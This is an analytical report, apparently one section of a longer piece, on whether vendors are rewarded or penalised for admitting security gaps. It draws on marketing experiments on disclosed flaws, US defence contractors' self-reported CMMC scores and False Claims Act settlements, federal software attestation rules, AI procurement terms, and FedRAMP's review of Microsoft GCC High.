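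Eisend's 2006 meta-analysis combined the results of the advertising experiments. On average, two-sided adverts made the source more credible, seemed more novel, provoked fewer negative thoughts, and improved both attitudes to the brand and stated intention to buy. However, advertisers choose which drawback to disclose, and they usually choose a mild one. The size of the benefit is also uncertain. Korkames, Stanley and Stremersch (2025) warn that meta-analyses in marketing can mislead unless researchers correct for bias, and their own benchmark for the overall effectiveness of advertising is lower than earlier ones.

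The effect of admitting a drawback can also depend on whether the speaker responds to it. Outside advertising, messages that raise an objection and rebut it tend to persuade better than one-sided messages, while messages that leave it unanswered tend to persuade worse. The few advertising studies of rebuttals show no clear difference. A vendor's plan to fix a flaw is a kind of rebuttal, at least for buyers who believe the vendor will meet its dates.

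In *When Blemishing Leads to Blossoming*, Ein-Gar, Shiv and Tormala (2012) describe the best-known case of a flaw helping a product, which they call the blemishing effect. In their first study, 141 people read an online description of hiking boots. Half read that the boots came in many colours, and half that they came in only two. The researchers distracted some of them by asking them to keep their eyes on the screen and count how often they looked away. In the second, an experimenter offered students a discounted chocolate bar and told some of them that it was slightly broken. The distracted students were about to sit an exam, while the others were walking around campus. The third study used champagne glasses that came without a hard box, and compared people who tend to judge things as a whole with people who go through the details.

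| Product and flaw | Measure | Low effort: no flaw / flaw | High effort: no flaw / flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boots, only two colours | Interest in buying, 1 to 7 | 3.29 / 4.26 | 4.24 / 3.36 |
| Chocolate, slightly broken | Bars bought per person | 0.21 / 0.41 | 0.43 / 0.25 |
| Glasses, no hard box | Willingness to try, 1 to 5 | 2.74 / 3.83 | 3.94 / 2.83 |

The flaw helped each time among people who were putting in little effort, and it roughly doubled sales of the chocolate. It did about as much harm among people who were paying attention. Ein-Gar and colleagues favour the explanation that a distracted reader forms a quick impression from the first good points, and a small contradiction then sends the reader back to those points, which now seem better. An attentive reader waits for all the information and counts the flaw against the product.

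If that is right, the flaw has to come after the praise. In a fourth study, 136 people saw a picture of the boots beside a slightly damaged shoebox, either before or after reading about seven good features. Distracted participants rated the boots 2.17 on a scale from −3 to 3 when the damage came last, and 1.45 when it came first. For attentive participants the order made no difference (1.87 and 1.88).

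The groups in these studies were small (roughly 20 to 60 people each), and several key comparisons only just reached statistical significance, so the true effects could well be smaller than those in the table. But the pattern recurred with different products and different ways of varying attention, which makes it more credible.

The most discouraging result for a vendor hoping that candour will earn trust comes from a follow-up with 75 distracted participants. Ein-Gar and colleagues asked them how honest, trustworthy, credible and authentic the seller was. The answers did not differ significantly between people who saw a damaged box and those who saw an undamaged one. The flaw was useful, but apparently not because it improved people's opinion of the seller. In this setting, then, admitting a small flaw would not make Larkfield's other 47 answers more believable.

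In *Positively useless*, Shoham, Moldovan and Steinhart found a similar effect through a different mechanism. Adding an irrelevant review to a set of positive ones increased people's preference for the product if the review gave one star, but not if it gave five, because the bad rating made them more confident that they had the complete picture. A few "no" answers on a form might reassure a buyer in the same way. But the review in these studies contained nothing relevant to the purchase, so a seller who relied on this effect would be admitting only trivial flaws.

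### Recent experiments on AI and honesty

To test w0 directly, researchers could show procurement officers two versions of the same vendor's form, one with 50 yeses and one with 47 yeses and three admitted gaps, and ask which they would shortlist. The researchers could also vary how serious the gaps were and whether the vendor promised a date for closing them. The nearest experiments since 2025 don't test this. Pfeuffer (2026), for example, studied how trustworthy people find AI products, using hypothetical products so that the answers would reflect only perception. Two other teams studied honesty about whether an organisation uses AI.

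In *AI-washing*, Nyilasy and Gangadharbatla (2025) presented 401 people with companies that told the truth about their use of AI, overstated it or denied it. Participants judged a false denial more harshly than an honest statement, and they reacted differently to the two kinds of lie. They could recognise the false claims as false, which a buyer reading an all-green form usually can't do. The result is therefore more relevant to F, the penalty after someone catches a false answer, than to the chance of winning the contract.

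*The disclosure dilemma* (2025), an experiment with 1,500 people, tested both disclosure at the start and discovery afterwards. Participants read public health messages that AI had written. When the institution disclosed this at the start, readers found the message less credible and retained 17% less of it, but they thought no worse of the institution. When they found out afterwards, their trust in the source fell substantially. Readers who were never told didn't suspect anything. In the vendor's formula, honesty lowered w0 immediately, while concealment raised F only if somebody revealed the truth, so an institution that expected never to be found out would have done best by saying nothing.

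Using AI to write a leaflet is not a safety gap, though, and neither experiment involved a professional buyer choosing between suppliers.

### From a damaged shoebox to a failed safety requirement

A risk analyst's job is to look for flaws, so an analyst is closer to the attentive participants than to a student on the way into an exam. Many analysts are overworked and skim, but that is unlikely to help the vendor. Those who filter the spreadsheet for "no" see the flaws before any of the strengths, which was the worse order for distracted readers.

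The hospitals also asked about the logs, so a vendor that answers "no" to question 31 has only done what the form required. An advertiser who mentions a drawback could have kept quiet, which is presumably why people give them credit for it. The vendor might earn more credit by volunteering a problem the form doesn't cover, such as a poor test result.

Larkfield has competitors, unlike the boots and glasses in these experiments. Participants who saw accuracy scores in the simulated AI market could switch freely to a better-looking system, and they mostly did. If a rival submits 50 yes answers and the hospitals believe them, Larkfield's admission gives the rival an advantage, even if the hospitals still think well of Larkfield.

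The kind of flaw also matters. Boots in two colours keep out as much water as boots in ten, so a buyer can weigh the choice of colours against the price and the warranty. A safety requirement is often a minimum that other strengths can't make up for. If support staff can open patients' letters without a second login step, well-written replies don't make the letters any safer, and patients who had no say in the purchase bear much of the risk. Ein-Gar and colleagues thought it possible, perhaps likely, that severe or central flaws would hurt a product regardless of the order in which buyers read the information or how much attention they paid.

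A failed requirement can also be evidence about everything the buyer hasn't checked, whereas a crushed shoebox reveals very little about the shoes' stitching. A vendor that hasn't tested its current version against prompt injection may have skipped other tests too, so the hospitals might reasonably trust even its true answers less.

Admitting each of Larkfield's three gaps probably wouldn't lower w0 by the same amount. The short log storage is the closest to a cosmetic flaw, and admitting it might leave w0 only a little below w1. Admitting the login gap could lower w0 far more. In the earlier example, lowering w0 from 0.55 to 0.45 tripled the penalty needed to make honesty pay. If admitting serious gaps lowers w0 the most, vendors need the largest penalties, or the most frequent checks, to admit the gaps that buyers most need to know about.

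## US defence contractors that score their own cybersecurity

The US Department of Defense, now also called the Department of War, asks many of its contractors to score their own cybersecurity against a published list of requirements. A firm with a few small gaps can admit them and still report a score close to the maximum, whereas many supplier questionnaires would make it choose between "yes" and "no". A firm that knowingly reports a false score risks a lawsuit for three times the government's loss.

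### How the score works

The list comes from NIST SP 800-171, a standard with 110 requirements for protecting sensitive but unclassified government information. A contractor starts with 110 points. Under the scoring rule on eCFR, the government's online code of regulations, it typically subtracts 1, 3 or 5 points for each requirement it doesn't meet. According to Ancitus, an online guide for contractors, a five-point failure could let an attacker significantly exploit the network or steal the protected information. A three-point failure has a confined effect, and a one-point failure has a limited or indirect one.

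SSE, a compliance vendor, counts 44 requirements worth five points, 14 worth three and 51 worth one. The remaining requirement, a written security plan, carries no points because nobody can assess the firm without it. A contractor that has only the plan therefore scores 110 − (44 × 5 + 14 × 3 + 51 × 1) = −203.

Suppose two invented firms, Alder and Birch, want to make parts for the Air Force. Each has 12 gaps.

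| | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Five-point gaps | 0 | 4 |
| Three-point gaps | 0 | 3 |
| One-point gaps | 12 | 5 |
| Points lost | 12 | 20 + 9 + 5 = 34 |
| Score | 98 | 76 |

A form that only counted the requirements each firm met would give both firms 98 out of 110. The weights show the buyer that Birch's gaps are much more serious. They are less helpful with partial compliance, because only two requirements, encryption and multi-factor authentication, earn partial credit. On any other requirement, a firm that has done most of the work loses as many points as one that has done none.

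The list covers how a contractor protects data, which is only part of what a buyer of AI wants to know. Larkfield could score 110 without testing its model against prompt injection.

Under the contract clause in the Code of Federal Regulations (2022), contractors also report the date on which they will reach 110. The form therefore allows for gaps, although contractors don't have to say how they will close them. When the department first required a current score from bidders, it said that no score would count as "passing", according to PubKGroup's *Parsing the Meaning of Performance Risk Scores*. Officials knew that self-reported scores might be wrong, and the DoD's (2020) scoring method assigns them a "Low" level of confidence.

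### Conditional status

In 2019, the Defense Department's inspector general found that contractors did not consistently meet the cybersecurity requirements, and in 2020 the department created the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) to check compliance. GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), an audit by Congress's watchdog, describes three levels. At Level 1, for the least sensitive information, a firm assesses itself every year against 15 basic requirements. Level 2 covers all 110 requirements, and either the firm or an accredited outside assessor checks them every three years, depending on the information involved. At Level 3, government assessors check 24 further requirements. Every firm must also affirm each year that it still complies.

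A Level 2 firm with gaps can receive a conditional status. *Plan of Action and Milestones requirements*, a section of the rules, sets the minimum score at 88 points, or 0.8 times the number of requirements. The remediation plan can include only one-point gaps, with one exception for firms that encrypt their data using software the government hasn't validated. It also can't include any of six one-point requirements that the rule lists by name, as SamSearch's *CMMC-AB Updates POA&M Rules for Level 2 Assessments* notes. A firm could therefore qualify with as many as 22 gaps if the plan was allowed to include all of them.

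With 98 points, Alder qualifies for conditional status if none of its 12 gaps is on the list of six. It can then win the contract immediately, but the contract rule in the Federal Register (2025) limits conditional status to 180 days. If any gap is still open on day 180, Alder loses the status and must start a new assessment. Ancitus' *Plan of Action & Milestones* warns that nobody can grant an extension.

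Birch doesn't qualify. It could raise its score to 91 by closing three of its five-point gaps, but the fourth would still disqualify it, as would its three-point gaps. To qualify, it has to close all seven larger gaps (unless one is the encryption exception), which would bring its score to 105. It would then have 180 days to close the smaller ones.

At Level 1, the rules don't allow a remediation plan. A firm that meets 14 of the 15 requirements gets the same result as one that meets none, so it has to fix the last gap, give up the work or lie.

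If an outside assessor found Alder's gaps, an outside assessor also confirms that Alder has closed them. But if Alder assessed itself, it also does the final check, according to Exostar, which sells compliance software. In that case, only Alder confirms that it met the 180-day deadline.

### The suspended outside checks

For now, most contractors still assess their own cybersecurity. The first phase of CMMC, which relies mainly on self-assessment, began on 10 November 2025. The second phase, due a year later, would have brought in outside assessors widely, but the Department of War suspended it on 13 July 2026. The department's *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026), which announced the suspension, keeps the self-assessments and adds "select government-led assessments". Davis Wright Tremaine's *Department of Defense Suspends CMMC Phase II* (2026) reports that contracting officers must remove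 requirements for outside or Level 3 assessments from both existing contracts and new tenders.

Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, gave two main reasons: compliance costs were driving small firms away, and there were too few assessors to meet the November deadline (Department of War's *War Department Changes Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Requirements* (2026)). The shortage was plausible, since GAO counted 92 authorised assessment firms in December 2025 for an industry of about 200,000 companies, though many of those companies wouldn't have needed an outside assessment. The department had estimated that an assessment would cost between $4,042 and $117,768, depending on the type.

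Contractors' own complaints were more mixed. Hive Systems' *CMMC Pause*, drawing on Federal News Network's reporting, describes the 997 responses to the department's request for comments. Some respondents objected to the price of outside assessments, but many pointed to software licences, specialised systems and documentation. These are largely costs of meeting requirements that had been in many of their contracts for years. Some of these costs recur even for compliant firms, so the complaints don't prove that anyone had falsely reported compliance, but they do suggest that some firms had not yet met the requirements.

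A departmental task force has since suggested several changes, Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reported on 27 October. According to Hive Systems, the options include a narrower second phase and different deadlines for closing some gaps. The department had approved none of them by the end of October. In September, Davies had acknowledged that the department still had to work out how to prove contractors' compliance, DefenseScoop reported.

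The suspension lowers p, the chance in the vendor's formula that someone catches a false answer. Outside assessments would have tested nearly every claim firms made at Level 2, whereas a government team that visits selected firms will leave most of those claims untested.

### What assessors find

Government audits give good reason to doubt contractors' claims, although they don't measure how far the average score is inflated. For its 2019 audit, the DoD Office of Inspector General picked 26 of 12,075 contractors with contracts worth at least $1 million and assessed nine. It did not choose them at random, so its findings can't give an industry-wide failure rate. The audit also came before contractors had to report scores.

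The department's own assessors have since published the ten gaps they find most often. Their slide presentation, *Defense Industrial Base Cybersecurity Assessment Center (DIBCAC)* (Henderson and Spence, 2022), ranks encryption that meets the federal standard first and multi-factor authentication second. Three of the other eight concern logs. Larkfield's gaps in logins and log storage were similar to those on the list. A contractor can lose five points for each of the top two, so the most common failures include some of the most serious.

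Some disagreements are about what counts as meeting a requirement. In an audit, the DoD Office of Inspector General (2022) recommended that a contractor encrypt sensitive data on its workstations. A senior official in the department's research office replied that the contractor already met the encryption requirements. If the buyer's own officials disagree about whether a contractor meets a requirement, the contractor can give itself the points in good faith.

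Outside assessors could be wrong too. The DoD Office of Inspector General (2025) found that the department had no process to ensure that the CMMC accreditation body authorised only assessors who met all the requirements.

Industry surveys are weaker evidence, but they cover more firms. MeriTalk reported that in a survey of 302 contractors by CyberSheath, a consulting firm that helps contractors comply, the average reported score rose from −25 in 2022 to 33 in 2025 and 51 in 2026. If these figures are roughly right, many contractors report scores far below 88 and are much more candid than the all-green questionnaires would suggest. Contractors may find gaps easier to admit when they have to enter a number and a completion date. They might also have been honest because a low score did not bar them from contracts at the time.

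Over the same period, the share of contractors who were very or extremely confident that their score was accurate fell from 94% in 2024 to 65% in 2026. This may be because preparing for an outside assessment made firms look more closely at their security. The median firm thought it was 70% ready for certification, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

MeriTalk reported very different results from a second survey. In it, 96% of respondents were confident that their score would survive a review, but only 60% had a current score on file. At least 36% were therefore confident about a score they did not currently have.

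### The False Claims Act

The US government can sue contractors under the False Claims Act, a Civil War-era law that covers anyone who knowingly makes a false claim for public money. A contractor that loses generally owes three times the government's damages, plus a penalty for each false claim. "Knowingly" includes deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard for the truth, so a firm can't protect itself by avoiding checking its logs. It isn't liable for an honest mistake.

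Trebling damages raises F, the penalty for a false answer. When Larkfield's only penalty was losing its $1 million contract, buyers had to catch more than one in four false answers for honesty to be more profitable. If a court treated the full $1 million as the government's loss, F would be $3 million and the threshold would fall to one in twelve. F is often lower than that, because a contractor can argue that the parts it delivered worked and the government lost little.

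The law also raises p by paying informants. A private person, often an employee, can file the lawsuit on the government's behalf and usually receives 15% to 25% of the money recovered if the government takes over the case, or 25% to 30% if it doesn't. An engineer who reported a gap to management already knows about it, while an auditor would have to find it. The reward gives that engineer a reason to speak up, though doing so risks their career in a fairly small industry.

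Hive Systems' *Update on the CMMC Pause* points out that firms have been liable for the false certification itself, so a contractor can be liable without an attack. In the insurance dispute over multi-factor authentication, by contrast, the insurer investigated only after a ransomware attack.

### MORSECORP's 104

MORSECORP, a contractor in Cambridge, Massachusetts, worked for the Army and the Air Force. In January 2021 it reported a cybersecurity score of 104. If that score were accurate, the firm would have had at most six gaps, all minor.

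MORSECORP later hired an outside consultant to assess its security. In July 2022, the consultant told the company that its score was −142, which was 246 points below the score it had given itself. The company had lost 252 of the 313 points it could lose.

The Justice Department's account doesn't establish whether anyone at MORSECORP knew in January 2021 that its score of 104 was wrong. The company may have misread the requirements or hardly checked. But in July 2022 its own consultant gave it a written assessment, and it left the 104 in the government's database for another 11 months. It corrected the score in June 2023, three months after the government served it with a subpoena about its cybersecurity.

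In March 2025 MORSECORP agreed to pay $4.6 million and accepted responsibility for the facts in the settlement. The case also covered other failures, including the use of an outside email host without making sure it met federal security standards, so the whole sum can't be attributed to the score. The whistleblower who brought the lawsuit received $851,000, or 18.5% of the settlement. DTC Inc.'s *Your SPRS Score Is a First Impression* (2026) uses the two scores as a warning to other contractors.

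The delay was probably an expensive mistake. There was no pass mark in July 2022, so reporting −142 would not have automatically disqualified MORSECORP. It would have been awkward, and the Army might have taken its work elsewhere. But waiting made it much harder for the company to argue that the false score was an innocent error.

In another settlement, Georgia Tech Research Corporation paid $875,000 in 2025 after the government alleged that Georgia Tech had reported a score of 98 for a campus-wide computer system that did not exist. This resembles Larkfield's option of narrowing "the system" until the answer is true, though Larkfield would still be describing a real system.

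### Aero Turbine reports itself

Aero Turbine, a Californian company that maintains military jet engines, settled a case in July 2025. According to the Justice Department, it had failed to meet some of the NIST requirements under an Air Force contract between 2018 and 2020. In 2019, the company and its private equity owner, Gallant Capital Partners, had also given a software company in Egypt access to files containing sensitive defence information.

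The two firms reported the problems to the government in writing, cooperated with the investigation and fixed the failures. They paid $1.75 million, and the Justice Department said publicly that they had earned credit for their conduct.

The difference between Aero Turbine's $1.75 million settlement and MORSECORP's $4.6 million is a poor measure of the reward for candour, because the contracts and failures were too different and the Justice Department did not say what Aero Turbine would have paid without the credit. The statute gives a clearer measure. A court can reduce the damages from triple to no less than double if a firm reports a violation within 30 days of learning of it, cooperates fully and comes forward before any legal action begins. On a loss of $1 million, that could save the firm $1 million.

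Aero Turbine admitted its failures after they had occurred. A contractor that honestly reports a score of 76 before signing is in a better position because it has made no false statement about it. It still faces some legal cost (L in the formula), because its contract may already require it to meet the standard, and the 76 would then be written evidence that it doesn't.

Suspending the outside assessments could make such cases more common. Ramish and Prince (2026) argue in *DOD's Cyber Certification Pause May Heighten FCA Risks* that the government will look harder at contractors' own statements now that it has no assessor's certificate to rely on. Both are lawyers who advise contractors, so they have some interest in the warning, but their reasoning is sound. With fewer routine checks, p depends more on whistleblowers and investigators.

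### Pressure at 88

A pass mark may just shift the temptation to lie to firms that score below it. The department set the mark deliberately. While it was revising CMMC, the official in charge of its assessors said that firms wanting a remediation plan would have to meet certain requirements and a minimum score, Inside Cybersecurity reported. This makes sense as security policy, since the government probably shouldn't send sensitive drawings to a firm with Birch's problems. But it also means that Alder can admit its gaps without losing much, while Birch can't.

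Suppose each firm is bidding for a $1 million contract. A false score of 110 would give either firm a 60% chance of winning, with a $3 million penalty if it is caught. Alder can bid honestly with conditional status, which might give it a 55% chance, so honesty pays if the government catches more than about one in 36 false scores. Birch, the firm with the serious gaps, has a far stronger reason to hide them. It has no chance if it answers honestly, so the government would have to catch more than one in three for honesty to pay.

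This temptation existed before the pass mark, though. MORSECORP reported its 104 when no score counted as failing. Contractors presumably expected buyers to prefer a high score, or did not want to put a very low one on record. For firms like Alder, conditional status should reduce the pressure, because the government now accepts a score of 98 for six months.

Alder faces the same problem again at the end of those six months. If it has closed 11 of its 12 gaps by day 179, it will lose the status if it reports truthfully. A firm that assesses itself could keep the status by falsely reporting the last gap as closed. Giving firms more time when only one minor gap remains would weaken the incentive to lie, but it would also give every firm less reason to hurry.

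The department could look for signs of this in its own database. An unusual number of scores at exactly 88, with few just below, would show that firms were responding to the mark. It wouldn't prove that they were lying, since a firm at 86 might fix two small gaps and stop there. Inspecting a random selection of the firms that scored 88 to 90 would help to distinguish real improvements from false scores, and the government-led assessments that replaced the outside ones could start with those firms.

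## Government forms for buying software and AI

In 2024, US agencies began using a form to vet software. It listed security practices, and a senior employee of the vendor signed to confirm that the company followed all of them. The form had no score or pass mark. A vendor that couldn't sign could send a remediation plan instead, but the agency then had to ask the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) for an extension or stop using the product. OMB dropped the requirement in January 2026, and the government is still working out what to ask of companies that sell it AI.

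### What the vendor signed

President Biden ordered the government to draw up secure software development practices in May 2021, five months after SolarWinds disclosed the attack on its software. Higgins and Bradley (2024), in *Interim Procedures for the Collection of Secure Software Development Attestations*, reproduced the attestation form for Commerce Department staff. On it, the software company's chief executive, or an employee with authority to bind the company, attested that the company "presently makes consistent use of" four groups of practices. The first is building software in secure environments, with multi-factor authentication and regular logging. The others are using automated tools or something comparable to keep its own code and other firms' components secure, recording where both came from, and checking for vulnerabilities before each release.

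Much of the wording leaves room for judgement. The vendor states that it encrypts sensitive data "to the extent practicable" and keeps records of its components "to the greatest extent feasible". This lets an honest company with imperfect practices sign, but it also helps a careless one defend its answer if challenged.

Requiring a senior executive's signature helps prevent a salesperson from giving a false answer to earn a commission while the company pays the penalty. The form also warned that a wilfully false answer could be a crime. But signatories vouched for their answers only "to the best of my knowledge", so a chief executive who never asked the engineers had less to fear than one who asked, learned that a requirement was unmet and signed anyway. The signature also covered future versions of the product until the vendor told agencies that its practices had changed, so the statement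 could become false without anyone signing a new one.

Larkfield could probably sign this form despite its three gaps. Its missing login step is in a support tool, and the form covers only the systems a vendor uses to develop and build software. Its 90-day logs record what the AI system writes, which the form doesn't cover. The form might cover prompt injection, because the vendor attests that it checks for "security vulnerabilities" before each release, but an ordinary code scan arguably satisfies that. A vendor with all the gaps that concern the hospitals could therefore give a federal buyer a fairly honest form that mentions none of them.

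### The remediation route

The form had no box for answering "no" beside each practice, so a vendor with a gap had to explain it in separate documents. In *Update to Memorandum M-22-18, Enhancing the Security of the Software Supply Chain*, Young (2023), then OMB's director, required the vendor to use these documents to name the practices it couldn't attest to, describe what it was doing to limit the risk in the meantime, and provide a remediation plan.

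The agency could keep using the software if it found the vendor's documents satisfactory and, at the same time, requested an extension from OMB with the vendor's plan attached. Otherwise, it had to stop using the software.

A candid vendor therefore made more work for its customer. If a vendor sent the Commerce Department a signed form, the official handling the purchase filled in an online questionnaire and went ahead. If the vendor sent other documents instead, the official also had to apply for an extension. If it sent neither, the official had to look for a different product whose maker had signed. The department could ask OMB for a waiver only if there was no alternative. The purchase was then on hold until OMB answered, and a refusal cancelled it.

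Under these procedures, a vendor that admitted a gap and offered a plan entered a negotiation, and a vendor that could offer neither a signature nor a plan was close to disqualified. The extra work alone could lower w0, the chance of winning with a candid answer. An official choosing between two similar products had good reason to prefer the one whose vendor had signed, even if the other vendor's gap was trivial.

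Large vendors probably had an easier time than a start-up with a single federal customer, which depended on one official's patience. When several agencies used a product with the same gap, OMB could appoint one of them to deal with the vendor for all of them, and OMB gave priority to requests that shared a plan.

### Two admissions at a pension agency

The most detailed evidence on how an agency handled these admissions comes from the Pension Benefit Guaranty Corporation (PBGC), which protects the pensions of about 31 million Americans. A 2025 report by its Office of Inspector General, *PBGC's Software Self-Attestation Efforts Need Improvement*, covers the agency's critical software, such as programs that control access to its systems. PBGC listed 75 of these products in December 2024. The auditors found two vendors that admitted they couldn't attest to every practice.

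| What the vendor sent | What the rules required | What PBGC did |
|---|---|---|
| An attestation form | Accept it only if complete | Held 26 forms, 16 of which did not follow the instructions |
| Its gaps and a remediation plan, but nothing on limiting the risk meanwhile | Stop using the product | Kept using it; the vendor later promised to finish by December 2025 |
| Its gaps, with no plan | Stop using the product | Kept using it and contacted the vendor |
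| No attestation yet (22 products) | Seek an extension or waiver, or stop | Planned to accept the risk |

PBGC told the auditors that it was waiting for OMB's guidance on extensions and waivers, and that a small agency lacks the leverage to make vendors comply fully. Both explanations are believable. PBGC, a pension insurer, has 75 critical products and can't easily replace one just because its vendor left out a paragraph.

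Admitting a gap seems to have caused the two candid vendors little trouble beyond some follow-up. It also gave them little advantage, since PBGC kept the products of vendors that sent nothing. A vendor watching this would learn that ignoring the request was as safe as admitting a gap. The auditors checked the forms for completeness but not accuracy, so they couldn't say how many of the signed ones left out a gap.

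Two vendors at one agency are too few to show how often companies used the remediation route. The *FY 2025 CIO FISMA Metrics* (2024), from OMB and CISA (the government's cybersecurity agency for civilian departments), required each agency to report how many extension requests it had sent with a vendor's plan attached. Government-wide totals are hard to find, and they would understate candour because they would omit vendors like the one at PBGC that admitted its gaps but supplied no plan.

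The audit also concerns products that PBGC already used, so it provides little evidence of how an honest answer affects a vendor's chances when several compete for a new contract. Bid protests, in which a losing bidder challenges the award, would be a better source because the decisions can describe how officials scored each bid. A useful case would involve two bidders with similar prices and technical scores, only one of which had disclosed a gap.

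### From a requirement to an option

In January 2025, President Biden ordered closer checks on the forms, but President Trump cancelled them that June. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), CISA would have verified that every form was complete, and the National Cyber Director would have published the results. The order also encouraged the director to refer vendors' failed attestations to the Attorney General. These checks would have caught blank fields more reliably than false statements, but the publicity alone might have made vendors more careful.

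The requirement ended on 23 January 2026, when OMB's director, Vought, rescinded both of the memoranda behind it in *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (Vought, 2026). He called the process "unproven and burdensome" and argued that it had put compliance ahead of real investment in security. The PBGC audit gives this some support, because staff there collected and stored forms that made no apparent difference to which software they used. But one would also expect that from a rule that nobody enforced.

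Agencies may still use the form, but they no longer have to ask OMB for an extension when a vendor admits a gap, and no government-wide rule requires them to drop the product. A vendor's candour therefore causes the buyer less trouble. A sensible official can read the plan, decide that the gap is minor and continue. But another official may reject the vendor or never ask the question, and a vendor can't easily tell in advance which kind it is dealing with.

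### Federal terms for AI

OMB's rules for buying large language models, set out in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), address a different concern. They carry out President Trump's order that the models agencies buy be reliable and free from "harmful ideological biases or social agendas". Fiddler AI's *What OMB M-26-04 Means for Federal Agencies Deploying AI* explains that agencies must write the principles of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality into their contracts. Compliance is "material to contract eligibility and payment", and an agency can terminate the contract of a vendor that doesn't comply. Fiddler sells tools for monitoring AI, so it benefits if buyers take the rules seriously.

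A vendor can show that its staff use a second login step, but it can't show that a model is neutral on every subject a user might raise. At most, it can honestly report that it tested certain topics and found problems with some of them. Buyers should want that detail, but a vendor whose payment depends on neutrality has a strong reason to write only "we comply". The word "material" adds to the risk on both sides, since the False Claims Act generally penalises only false statements that matter to the government's decision to pay.

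The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that other agencies buy through, has been drafting broader terms. The March 2026 draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), told contracting officers to put a new clause in every contract for AI capabilities. Fox Rothschild's *What GSA's New Draft AI Procurement Clause Could Mean* (2026) lists six main obligations in that draft, the first of which is to identify any AI system the contractor uses to do the work.

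Contractors objected, and GSA published a revision on 17 June (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026, *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*). The revised clause applies only where an LLM processes government data. The law firm PilieroMazza considers the obligations on contractors still covered "far more detailed and enforceable" than before. The clause was still a proposal in August.

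The duty to identify AI systems produces an inventory, which Larkfield could complete by naming its model, supplier and version without mentioning any of its three gaps. The inventory is still useful because an agency that knows which model it is using can look up that model's known problems.

A vendor that discovers a gap after signing needs to know whether reporting it will end the contract. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) discusses written notice and a chance to fix the problem before GSA terminates for cause. A contract with that protection works a little like a remediation plan, since the vendor can report the gap and still have time to fix it. Without it, the vendor would do better to fix the gap quietly and hope nobody notices.

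Contractors have also asked for more time as a group. PSC (2026), a trade association for government contractors, urged GSA to phase the clause in and to change duties it considers unworkable for developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download. PSC may well be right that the schedule is unrealistic. A phased start also gives every company time to meet the requirements without disclosing which ones it fails, so lobbying through a trade association is a much safer way to ask for an extension than admitting a gap.

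### A county's fact sheet

Some local governments ask AI vendors open questions. Sacramento County's *AI Fact Sheet for Third Party Systems* has fields for the system's purpose, the domain it is meant for and its training data. Under training data, the county asks what data was used and how often the vendor adds more. It also provides a completed example, which shows vendors how much detail to give.

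Vendors can't answer these questions with "yes", so it is harder for them to claim that they meet every requirement. A vendor that trained its system only on letters from adult patients can say so without failing a requirement, which would be important for a children's clinic to know. But the vendor can also write "a large and diverse dataset", and the experiments on silence suggest that many readers won't be suspicious enough of that answer. The effect of an admission depends on the reviewer, who may mark the vendor down, ask a follow-up question or file the sheet without reading it.

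Few state contracts seem to turn such answers into obligations. The Federation of American Scientists' *How State Should Purchase AI to Ensure Accountable Use* (2026) analysed more than 1,000 AI contracts from California, Florida and Utah. It found that 77% of their provisions were boilerplate, 5.3% addressed transparency and 3.0% addressed cybersecurity. Because these are shares of provisions, not contracts, one strict security clause in a long contract would barely change them. Even so, the low shares suggest that states often rely on vendors' general promises about transparency and cybersecurity.

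The Federation recommends that states require vendors to submit a fact sheet to win or renew a contract. This could encourage candour, provided that the state rejects vendors who don't submit a sheet but doesn't automatically reject others for what they write in it. Reviewers would then decide how much an admitted gap should count against a vendor.

One state also often negotiates a contract that other states and local governments adopt without running their own competition. A careful reviewer in the first state could therefore protect dozens of later buyers, but a gap the reviewer missed would affect just as many. The Federation puts the median state AI contract at about $1 million, the same as Larkfield's invented contract, but a vendor that loses the first contract by admitting an unmet requirement could lose the later ones as well.

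### When the vendor pays the assessor

A software vendor could avoid signing the federal form by attaching an outside firm's assessment. Many of the firms it could use also work for FedRAMP, the federal programme that reviews cloud services used by agencies, including AI tools. The vendor chooses and pays the assessor. FedRAMP knew that an assessor that asked too many awkward questions might lose the client, so it encouraged assessors to pass on privately any concerns they were unwilling to raise with the client or put in an official report.

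ProPublica, an investigative newsroom, found that two assessors, Coalfire and Kratos, privately warned FedRAMP in 2020 about GCC High, a Microsoft cloud service for sensitive government data. A former FedRAMP reviewer recalled that both had found it "difficult to impossible" to get enough information from Microsoft for a proper assessment. Kratos stands by its official assessment, which recommended the product, and denies that it would approve anything it couldn't fully vet. Microsoft said that it had always responded to requests and knew of no private warnings.

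If the reviewer is right, FedRAMP learned through the private channel about a problem it might otherwise have missed. But other agencies could read only the official assessment, which was more favourable than the assessors' own views. In related reporting by ProPublica, a former Microsoft employee compared the company's part in these assessments to "leading the witness".

Vendors' staff can also deceive a conscientious assessor. In December 2025, the Justice Department announced charges against a former Accenture employee, alleging that she hid a cloud platform's deficiencies from assessors and told colleagues to do the same during demonstrations. She has pleaded not guilty, and prosecutors did not charge Accenture.

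FedRAMP's reviewers had their own doubts about GCC High and asked Microsoft for diagrams showing where the service encrypts data as it moves between servers, suggesting it start with email. They told ProPublica that Amazon and Google routinely supplied such diagrams. Microsoft sent a paper on its encryption strategy that left out the details, and later versions never satisfied the reviewers. John Bergin, who represented Microsoft in the talks, blamed FedRAMP for having no standard for the diagrams. In October 2023, after 480 hours of review and 18 technical sessions, FedRAMP ended the process and told Microsoft to start again.

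By then, the Justice Department had been using GCC High for more than three years, and other agencies had taken its approval as a sign that the product met federal standards. The department's chief information officer sided with Microsoft. FedRAMP's new director restarted the review in 2024, and a new team finished reviewing two of the product's many services. The team reported "a lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture".

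FedRAMP authorised GCC High anyway, on 26 December 2024. Refusing would have affected the agencies that already used it. The programme attached conditions and, in a cover report, listed the product's deficiencies, warned of unknown risks and urged agencies to review the package carefully. Microsoft says it has met the conditions.

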